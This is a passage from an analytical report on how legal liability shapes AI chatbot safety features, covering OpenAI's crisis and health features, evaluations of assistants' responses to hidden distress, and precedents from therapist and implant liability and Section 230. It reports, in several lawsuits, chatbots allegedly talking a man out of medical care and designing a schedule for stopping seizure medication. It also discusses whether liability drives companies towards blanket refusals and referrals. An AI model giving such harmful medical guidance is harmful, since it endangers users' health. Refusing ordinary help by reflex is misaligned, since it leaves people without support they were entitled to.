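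The feature also addresses the Raines' complaint that OpenAI told nobody about the messages its software flagged. Parental alerts covered teenagers whose parents had linked an account, and Trusted Contact extended the idea to adults such as Zane Shamblin.

But few people may know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked an editor and several other users, and none had seen a prompt about it. A colleague who created a new account saw no mention of it either, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. It said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts.

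Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be better to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, some of whom had asked for a similar feature in focus groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who have never told anyone and believe they are a burden.

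A feature that few people turn on creates little liability and protects few people. Public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI is keeping the feature quiet for legal reasons or to avoid asking new users about suicide when they came for something unrelated, such as a recipe.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. The company said it was meant to help people understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan diets or exercise. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* noted that OpenAI's fine print included a disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment.

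ChatGPT Health's disclaimer is hard to reconcile with some of the uses OpenAI suggested. One of its sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?", which someone who takes medicine for high cholesterol would ask to monitor a disease. The FDA gave little weight to disclaimers in Whoop's case, but it has not publicly taken that position on ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI opened the feature to American adults on 23 July. In testing, more than 70 per cent of health conversations took place outside the separate space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on users' records in any conversation, with their permission. OpenAI left January's sentence about diagnosis and treatment out of the July announcement, which instead includes the milder statements that ChatGPT supports professional care without replacing it and can make mistakes. The change may mean little, since a company can keep a disclaimer in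 its terms without repeating it in every announcement.

OpenAI's specific health claims are about the quality of its models' answers. It calls GPT-5.6 Sol its "strongest model yet for health" and reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also claims progress in recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI promises users that they will feel more informed, which is vague and hard to disprove. It does not claim that people who connect their records see a doctor sooner or get healthier. The FTC would expect trials to support such a claim.

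Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI the day before it launched Health in ChatGPT in July. He alleges that GPT-4o, an older model, talked him out of getting care before a nearly fatal blood clot, and he wants a court to halt the health feature until independent auditors verify that it is safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI responded by repeating its disclaimer that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports.

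Despite these disclaimers, plaintiffs have accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a later suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication. A general statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor is a weak answer to an allegation that it gave specific medical instructions.

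### Why the dates prove little

Winters's lawsuit came a day before the launch but can't have prompted it, because people had been testing the feature since January. The coming launch could have influenced when the lawsuit was filed, since lawyers who want a court to halt a product have a reason to file when it is about to reach more people. The FDA's new guidance can't have inspired ChatGPT Health, which came out a day later, because OpenAI had already spent two years working on health answers with more than 260 physicians.

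Legal events are also so common that most launches will follow one closely by chance. Suppose that relevant lawsuits, rulings and laws arrive at random, on average once every 30 days. The probability that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

About five of the eight entries in the table would then follow a legal event within 30 days even if the companies ignored the law. The real rate in 2026 was probably higher. ChatGPT for Teens appeared on the day the states' trial against Meta opened, but OpenAI must have started building it before then.

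A better sign that legal pressure shaped a feature is that it matches what plaintiffs or regulators demanded. The parental alerts do, and OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls. The Raines' lawsuit probably sped up the alerts and shaped their form, but OpenAI had already begun some of the work. It wrote on 4 August, before the Raines sued, that it was developing tools to detect distress.

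For Meta's limits on teenagers' use, nobody has to infer anything from dates, because a settlement and a court order required them.

### Character.AI's closed chats

Character Technologies announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it capped their use, starting at two hours a day. The company cited questions from regulators and critical news reports among its reasons, which makes this the strongest case in the table for legal pressure causing a change. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was also pending.

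The company withdrew an engagement product, which is close to the opposite of the theory that liability pushes companies away from wellbeing features and toward engagement. No company in the table withdrew a wellbeing feature.

It is less clear whether teenagers are better off. Some of them presumably found the characters comforting, and they can move to another chatbot in a minute. The best available figures are for British adults. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a poll by the charity Mental Health UK of people who used chatbots for their mental health. It found that 66 per cent considered them beneficial and 20 per cent said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11 per cent reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm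 or suicide. These figures are self-reported, and lonely 14-year-olds talking to a fictional lover may fare much worse. Still, a ban removes any benefits along with the harms.

### How assistants respond to distress

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 4.1.

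Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, suspected that such tests mostly use clear statements of distress, while real people mention their troubles in passing. They worked with three mental health support workers from a London service to write nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each, a user sends 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and also gives five signs of trouble. A mild one is "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In some conversations all five signs appear in the last message, and in others one appears every five messages.

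Two of the support workers decided how strong a reply each scenario needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker standard. A language model then graded the final reply in more than 7,400 conversations. One of the researchers independently graded 80 replies and agreed closely with the model's grades.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
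|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Most of the models look better in the last column. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support when the signs were spread out, but almost never as firmly as the support workers wanted. Experts disagree about how firm a chatbot should be, and many users would resent one that refused to answer an everyday question until they had called a doctor. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety filters that companies add to their apps, so ChatGPT may do better. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to notice indirect signs that emerge over time.

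Peart and colleagues suggest that the law may contribute to this gap. California and New York require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and families sue over deaths. A company can write a rule for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test it and defend it in court, but it is much harder to specify a reply to five passing remarks. If they are right, liability encourages companies to build safeguards but steers them towards the cases lawyers can most easily describe.

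That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Anthropic operates under the same laws and its models did far better. OpenAI has faced many more lawsuits over users' deaths, and GPT-5.5 did about as badly as the models from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta when the signs were spread out. The researchers also point to the companies' guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, while OpenAI tells its models never to override a user's request. The researchers could not determine which explanation is correct.

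Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for children, tested ChatGPT before and after the teen mode launched, using more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered mostly to invented teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that after the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that the prompt called for one. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, and its messages were about half as long as before, which may help a teenager in a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

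The parental alerts performed worst. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. On an account that testers had used for weeks before the launch, two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only later, so parents would not have known about it.

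These missed alerts could expose OpenAI to liability under the rule on voluntary undertakings. Removing the alerts would be the easiest legal protection, but making them work would be better, and other companies have shown that this is possible. When testers made similar disclosures to AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes, according to Common Sense Media. Not every app that promises mental health support protects its users well, though. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) tested five therapy apps and rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

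### Whether users heed disclaimers and crisis messages

These evaluations measure what chatbots write, and there is much less evidence about what users do after reading it. Anthropic tells its users that crisis counselling consistently reduces distress, but the studies it refers to cover people who reached a counsellor. Most of the benefit of a crisis message depends on how many readers call.

Interviews give some reason to doubt that users absorb disclaimers. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that the privacy law covering therapists also protected what they told a chatbot. They also tended to assume that a chatbot that sounded as empathetic as a person would be as accountable as one. The researchers recruited a small group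 online and did not test any disclaimer, so the study can't show that better wording would have corrected these beliefs.

A company could test whether these messages change what users do. OpenAI could show two versions of its crisis-line message at random and count how many people in each group tap the number. Both versions would include the number, because it would be wrong to withhold it from people who need it. The company could do the same with medical disclaimers and ask users a week later whether they had seen a doctor. But if the messages changed nothing, the company would have produced evidence against one of its main defences in court.

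## Measured effects of added liability on therapists and implant makers

Economists have studied the effects of liability in psychotherapy and medical implants, two fields where liability rose sharply for some people and not for others. This is better evidence than launch dates and founders' accounts, which are weak evidence of what liability does. In both fields, the added liability seems to have done unintended harm, though the evidence on implants is much stronger. Other studies have found that moderate liability encourages companies to develop new products.

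### The duty to protect a patient's intended victim

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. The woman was Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar. The officers detained him, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

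In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect someone the therapist has never met, despite the general rule against such duties. OpenAI denies having this kind of special duty. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court held that the parents could sue over the failure to warn, but did not decide whether Poddar's therapists had been negligent.

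Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable for the sake of saving lives, and that it would judge therapists by ordinary professional skill, not by hindsight. Justice Mosk wrote that holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", and he would have limited the duty to those who had actually predicted it.

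Justice Clark dissented because he thought the duty was "certain to result in a net increase in violence". He expected some dangerous people to avoid treatment and others to come but say less. He also thought that a warning would destroy the trust that made treatment work, and that therapists who feared being sued would commit harmless patients to hospital.

### Did the duty increase homicide?

Clark's prediction can be tested because states adopted the duty at different times and in different forms. By 2012, 23 states had written a mandatory duty into statute. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state before and after a change in its law and uses states whose law did not change at that time to estimate what would have happened anyway. Edwards found that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. If that rate is per 100,000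 people a year, as is usual, the increase would mean about 40 more killings a year in a state of 10 million.

An earlier version appears in Edwards (2011), *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, a dissertation that uses national health statistics on homicide and police data on killings by someone the victim knew. The police data suit the question well because patients mostly threaten relatives. Edwards also tried dating each duty from lower-court rulings. The dissertation runs the model on manslaughter too, presumably as a check, since a duty triggered by threats should have less effect on unplanned killings. Edwards reports that the result held under different models and in tests designed to expose a false finding.

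Edwards proposed two explanations for the increase in homicides. The published article suggests that patients forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. A January 2010 draft, quoted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), suggests that therapists have an incentive not to see the riskiest patients. The homicide figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record who was in treatment, who was turned away or who kept quiet.

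There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. If the duty raised homicides by 5 per cent, it caused about one in every 21 killings in the states that had it, which is a lot for a rule that most violent people have probably never heard of. Homicide also rose and fell steeply in the decades after *Tarasoff*, and if it rose most in states that happened to adopt the duty, the estimate could include killings that the law didn't cause. The estimate could also be wrong if the duty's effect grows over time, because states that adopted it early then make a poor comparison for states that adopted it late. The estimate fell from 9 per cent in the draft to 5 per cent in the article. Such revisions are normal, but they suggest that the figure depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

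Evidence on how clinicians responded to the duty is mixed. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) suggests that they rarely followed it as the law specified. If so, few patients can have lost trust in a therapist because of a proper legal warning. But a therapist who fears being sued can turn away an angry man without warning anyone, and *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* describes the duty as a continuing source of concern, "even anxiety", for the profession. Clark may well have been right that the duty would do some harm, but a single comparison of states does not establish that it increased killings by 5 percent.

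Later research on suicide is closer to the chatbot lawsuits. Courts traditionally did not hold doctors liable for a patient's suicide, because they treated the suicide itself as the cause of death. About half the states keep that rule, while others have dropped it or made exceptions for psychiatrists or for all doctors. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, compared the states and concluded that expanding psychiatrists' liability "may have an adverse effect". They suggest keeping or reviving the old rule for mental health specialists. Their comparison raises some of the same doubts as Edwards's, since states that changed the rule may have differed in other ways. It also isn't independent confirmation, because Edwards worked on both studies.

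### Why suppliers abandoned implant makers

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, used about five cents' worth of DuPont's material in each one. Surgeons liked the implants until some began to break up and damage the surrounding bone. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay damages.

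Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over jaw implants, from which it had earned a few thousand dollars in total. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. During the same period, women with silicone breast implants sued the silicone suppliers.

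Suppliers began to leave the market. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a January 1993 letter reproduced by Galasso and Luo, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

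Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose implant makers buy a quantity 1 − p at price p, so nobody buys at a price of 1 or above, and each unit sold brings the supplier an expected legal cost of l. If the material costs nothing extra to make, the supplier's profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when

p = (1 + l) / 2

As the supplier's legal cost, l, rises, the price goes up and fewer implant makers can afford to develop products. Once l reaches 1, it equals the most any buyer would pay, so the supplier does better to leave the market. Leaving costs the supplier little if, like DuPont, it makes nearly all its money in other industries.

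### The 36 per cent fall in patents

Galasso and Luo measured the effect of added liability by comparing implant patents with other medical device patents between 1985 and 1995. They used 46,645 US patents in 2,696 narrow categories, and counted a category as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, which companies might have abandoned simply because the products had failed.

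Patenting in implants and in other devices followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant categories averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36 per cent below the 1.54 implied by the trend in other devices. The gap widened as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the researchers' preferred estimate, so companies were also bringing fewer products to market.

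The loss of suppliers is the most convincing explanation for the fall in implant patents. Patients' fear of implants could also have caused it, as could implant makers' fear of being sued themselves, but hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations. American companies' implant patents also fell significantly compared with those of foreign companies selling in the United States, which faced the same patients and liability law but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Patents for the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, so the lawsuits against suppliers mainly held back innovation by the suppliers' customers.

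The researchers put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, but call the calculation illustrative. It does not fully count the injuries patients avoided because some bad implants never reached them. The study is therefore good evidence that liability reduced innovation, but much weaker evidence that patients were worse off overall.

Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects from liability companies that supply materials and parts for implants, if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not defective. Implant makers remain liable. About a year later, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply. Implant patenting by American companies took four or five years to return to its old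 level relative to other devices.

Galasso and Luo call this pattern "only suggestive", partly because implant makers were also finding other materials and promising to cover their suppliers' legal costs. Patenting recovered but did not rise above its old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

### When liability encourages innovation

In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore measured liability by the cost of liability insurance, and innovation by new products and by R&D intensity (research and development spending relative to sales). At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation, and at the average level they raised R&D intensity by 15 per cent. At very high levels, they reduced innovation.

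Some liability gives a company a reason to design a safer product, but too much may make it better off selling nothing new. However, the study compares companies and does not follow a sudden change, so companies that innovate more may attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, but acknowledges that "Sorting out causality remains difficult". He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd in which states that limited liability had fewer accidental deaths, which is evidence against the idea that more liability always means more safety.

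Lawsuits against the makers of a product seem to do less lasting damage than the suits against DuPont. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Defending a major group of lawsuits took a company about seven years on average, and during that time it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product in the same category as the one in the lawsuits. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer.

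The delay may occur because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. California's rule in *Ault* creates the same worry for OpenAI. The study also bears on whether companies should publish what they know. For two decades the FDA kept some injury reports out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports significantly affected the likelihood of litigation, presumably because lawyers find cases by reading them.

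### How far the results apply to chatbots

The implant study is most relevant to companies that supply language models to other companies. Suppose a start-up with a chatbot for anxious users pays a model developer $20,000 a year. If each lawsuit cost the developer as much as DuPont's did on average, the developer would lose money on this customer once the chance of being sued exceeded about one in three a year, even if it never paid damages. It could avoid the risk by banning mental health apps in its terms of use. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this might happen, because many of its start-ups would go bankrupt before they could pay a large claim. The therapy start-up Yara could not have paid one.

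An AI start-up can replace its supplier more easily than an implant maker could, because it can download a model and run it on its own computers. Losing one developer's model would therefore probably do less damage than losing DuPont's polymers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also see conversations and change how the model responds, while DuPont had no control over what Vitek did with its material. The case for protecting suppliers is therefore weaker for AI. The 1998 law gives even less support to proposals to shield chatbot makers themselves, because it left implant makers liable.

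Edwards's explanations apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot company can close accounts or make its chatbot refuse to discuss violence, much as a nervous therapist turns people away, though it does not choose its users one by one. A company can also change its policy for every user at once, whereas thousands of therapists each decide how to respond to a new duty. Users who fear being reported can switch to another chatbot. Others may wrongly assume that the law keeps their chats private, as the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed did.

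Clark's argument also assumes that treatment works. If therapy makes a violent man less dangerous, driving him away from it leads to more deaths. It is much less clear that a general chatbot has this effect, and the families suing over the Florida and Tumbler Ridge shootings allege the opposite. If they are right, a duty that drove such users away might reduce violence. Clark's warning applies fully to a chatbot that does help people in distress.

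Developers can change software daily, so a lawsuit need not delay safer versions for seven years. A company can fix a chatbot without applying to the FDA, unless the chatbot is a medical device. But the company can remove a helpful feature just as quickly, and outsiders may never notice. Researchers could not detect the loss from patents, since few companies would patent a break reminder or a better reply to someone in despair.

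Psychological harm is harder to trace to a product than an injury from a broken implant, so many injured users will never win compensation. That probably keeps liability low relative to sales for the largest companies, in the range where Viscusi and Moore found that it encouraged innovation. Even Meta's settlement with the states is small compared with its revenue. But one lawsuit can cost a start-up more than a year's sales. The same rule could therefore lead OpenAI to build better safeguards and a small company to close, though Viscusi and Moore studied only large companies.

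### What a study of chatbots would need

Comparing American states, as Edwards did, would often fail for chatbots, because a company may respond to one state's law by changing its chatbot nationwide. States without the law would then be affected too, so they could not serve as a comparison. Researchers could instead compare companion chatbots with coding assistants, if a new law covered only companion chatbots, or compare countries where companies offer different versions of their chatbots.

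Researchers would have to start collecting data before the law changed, by saving companies' advertising and running the same test conversations with each chatbot every week. Each of the three questions about liability needs its own measure.

| Question | What to record | Sign that liability had the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law discourage claims? | Download pages, advertisements and disclaimers | Companies drop claims but keep the features |
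| Does it discourage building? | Working features, and replies to the test conversations | Helpful features disappear or refusals increase |
| Does it push companies towards engagement? | Time spent, return visits, and what companies reward staff for | Covered products shift towards engagement more than similar products outside the law |

Measuring what happens to users is the hardest part. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, and that a change in the law raises this by 5 per cent, Edwards's figure for homicide. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe roughly

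2 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 6,300

deaths in each group, which means following about 63 million users in each for a year. With a depression questionnaire, the same formula gives 6,300 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Both figures are minimums, because a law affects all of a chatbot's users at once, and the study would need many chatbots as well as many people.

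Questionnaires would miss the rarest and worst outcomes, but they could show whether users became lonelier or more depressed after losing a feature. Researchers would have to keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot, because Clark was worried about those who switched to another one or gave up chatbots altogether.

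## The Prodigy ruling, Section 230 and a proposed shield for chatbots

Like online services before them, chatbot companies worry that protecting users will make them easier to sue. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy was more exposed to libel claims than its competitors because it had promised families a wholesome service and moderated its message boards to provide one. Congress undid the ruling within nine months by passing Section 230. Some writers now want a similar shield for chatbots that try to help people in distress.

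### CompuServe and Prodigy

Libel law treats a newspaper as a publisher, which is responsible for a false statement it prints as if it had made the statement itself. A bookshop is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that something it sold was defamatory. Courts had to decide which of the two an online service resembled.

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop. CompuServe's journalism forum carried a newsletter called Rumorville, and a competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over statements about it in the newsletter. CompuServe had hired another company to manage the forum and had no chance to read the newsletter before it went online. As Internet Library quotes the ruling, CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. The competitor had no evidence of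 this, so CompuServe won without a trial.

In October 1994, an unidentified user of Prodigy's Money Talk board accused a securities firm, Stratton Oakmont, and its president of criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, held that Prodigy was a publisher. He relied on what Prodigy had said about itself and what it had done.

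Since 1990 Prodigy had called itself a family-oriented network. One of its directors had written newspaper articles that compared it to a newspaper and said that, unlike its competitors, it controlled what appeared on its boards. Prodigy also had content guidelines, software that scanned every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts that broke the rules. The software would not have caught a false accusation that contained no offensive language, but Ain still counted it against Prodigy. He wrote that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had opened it to greater liability than CompuServe. He did not say whether the advertising or the moderation alone would have been enough.

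Ain considered the objection that his ruling would make other services stop moderating. He replied that the objection wrongly assumed "the market will refuse to compensate" a service for its added control and legal exposure. In terms of the earlier inequality, he expected the revenue from families to exceed the added liability. He may have been right, but he cited no figures, and Prodigy was already handling 60,000 messages a day, any of which might be libellous.

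Some people thought the ruling was fair. In an exchange preserved by ibiblio, the chairman of an editorial board argued that Prodigy should not be able to "tout general control over content and then evade liability". This is a good argument for letting disappointed families sue Prodigy for false advertising, but a weaker one for letting Stratton Oakmont sue, because Prodigy had promised the firm nothing.

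According to MediaLawLetter (1995), the ruling opened the way for a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careful enough. The ruling itself did not make Prodigy pay, and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit before trial, after Prodigy apologised. Stratton Oakmont closed in April 1996 over fraudulent conduct, and its founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and money laundering, according to Wikipedia's *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Services Co*. A jury might therefore have found that the anonymous user's statements were true.

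### What Congress changed

Section 230 became law in February 1996, too soon after the ruling for anyone to learn whether services would have stopped moderating. One of the law's stated purposes, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is "to remove disincentives" for tools that help parents restrict what their children see online.

Section 230's main protections are in paragraphs (c)(1) and (c)(2). Under (c)(1), nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This would have defeated Stratton Oakmont's claim regardless of how Prodigy had advertised itself or how many other posts it had deleted. Paragraph (c)(2) protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. On its own, (c)(2)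 would have protected Prodigy for removing posts, but arguably not for missing the one that led to the lawsuit.

Only paragraph (c)(2) of Section 230 requires good faith. Paragraph (c)(1) has no condition about care or knowledge, so it equally protects services that moderate diligently, never moderate, or knowingly leave a false post up. Congress removed the penalty for moderating that the Prodigy ruling had created, but it also gave services like CompuServe more protection than CompuServe had won in court.

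Congress objected to one result of Section 230 in 2018, when it removed the law's protection against some sex trafficking claims and declared that certain websites had "done nothing" to prevent the trafficking of children.

### Miers and Yeh's case for less liability

Jess Miers and Ray Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding companies liable for users' suicides will make chatbots worse at helping people. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a student.

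Miers and Yeh are mainly concerned with people who are unhappy but not in crisis. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, they write, and some avoid crisis lines for fear that the police will come. A chatbot is always available and, for now, unlikely to call the police. But if a company can be liable for any conversation later linked to a suicide, it has to be wary of every conversation about distress. Miers and Yeh expect companies to refer users to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, whether or not they have mentioned suicide, or to end the conversation. Either response could leave someone feeling ashamed or dismissed, and less willing to talk.

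They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicidal users, because some users will harm themselves however good the detection is. They say something similar has already happened on social media, where companies under pressure from regulators hid or banned discussion of suicide and drove it to places with less support. They ask lawmakers to fund better tools and consider shields like those in Section 230.

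Part of this prediction is plausible. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* already relies on a count of referrals, and laws such as California's SB 243 require chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users. The prediction about investment has less support so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have added detection and support while lawsuits were pending. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, sympathetic to Miers and Yeh's view, concedes that legislation "hasn't stopped companies like Google and OpenAI from improving their models". It warns that litigation still could, and that smaller companies have less room to experiment. Its example is Nomi, whose companion chatbot stays in character during sensitive conversations because users may reject help from a character that suddenly becomes impersonal.

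### What the user surveys can support

Miers and Yeh cite two surveys as evidence that chatbots help. In the first, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for over a month. They emailed people on a list of users, paid each participant $20 and collected the answers in late 2021. Thirty participants, or 3 per cent, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers had not asked about this, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

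The survey can't show how many suicides Replika prevented or caused. It had no comparison group of similar students who had never used Replika, it excluded anyone who had given up on the app within a month, and it could not include users who had died. The researchers acknowledge selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such apps work.

Miers and Yeh also write that most participants described Replika as a friend or confidant. In the closest result, the researchers classed 501 of 1,006 participants, just under half, as using it as a friend or companion. About 24 per cent reported positive changes in their lives, and 37 per cent reported no positive outcome.

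Replika's practice at the time also weakens the argument against crisis referrals. The app immediately referred users to a crisis line or similar service if they typed keywords about depression, suicide or abuse. The 30 people who credited it with saving them were therefore using a chatbot that already did much of what Miers and Yeh fear liability will produce. The survey doesn't show whether the referrals helped, but they evidently didn't stop these people from valuing the app.

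Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critique in the same journal in November 2025. SOCKS, Zimmerman's research group at the University of Vermont, says they objected that the study left out how Replika was marketed and used. According to a further response on The Luddite, there is a significant chance that participants were using Replika for its romantic or sexual features. If so, the results may not apply to someone who asks ChatGPT for advice about a bad week. That is no reason to doubt that the 30 reports were sincere.

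The second survey has a better sample but a milder question. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025), McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, drawn from nationally representative panels. They found that 13.1 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when "sad, angry, or nervous", and 92.7 per cent of those users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The survey did not cover suicide or diagnosed mental illness.

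*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up conducted in November 2025, found that use had risen to 19.2 per cent. Of those users, 25 per cent called the advice very helpful and 66.7 per cent somewhat helpful. The researchers warn that a chatbot may seem helpful because it flatters people, which is one of the faults alleged in the lawsuits. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for advice, so a parent or doctor would often have no chance to correct bad advice.

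Both surveys support the claim that many people would miss these conversations if companies stopped offering them. Neither measured what companies do when they fear being sued, so the claim that liability makes chatbots worse depends on Miers and Yeh's reasoning about incentives.

### Masnick's comparison with Prodigy

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, connected the proposal to Prodigy in the post *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. He argues that if the 1995 ruling had stood, lawyers would have told online services "don't touch anything", and that chatbot companies now have the same reason to avoid conversations about mental health. He would most like them to build a system that uses AI to spot people at risk and trained humans to step in, but he thinks a company that builds one under the present rules creates "a liability sinkhole".

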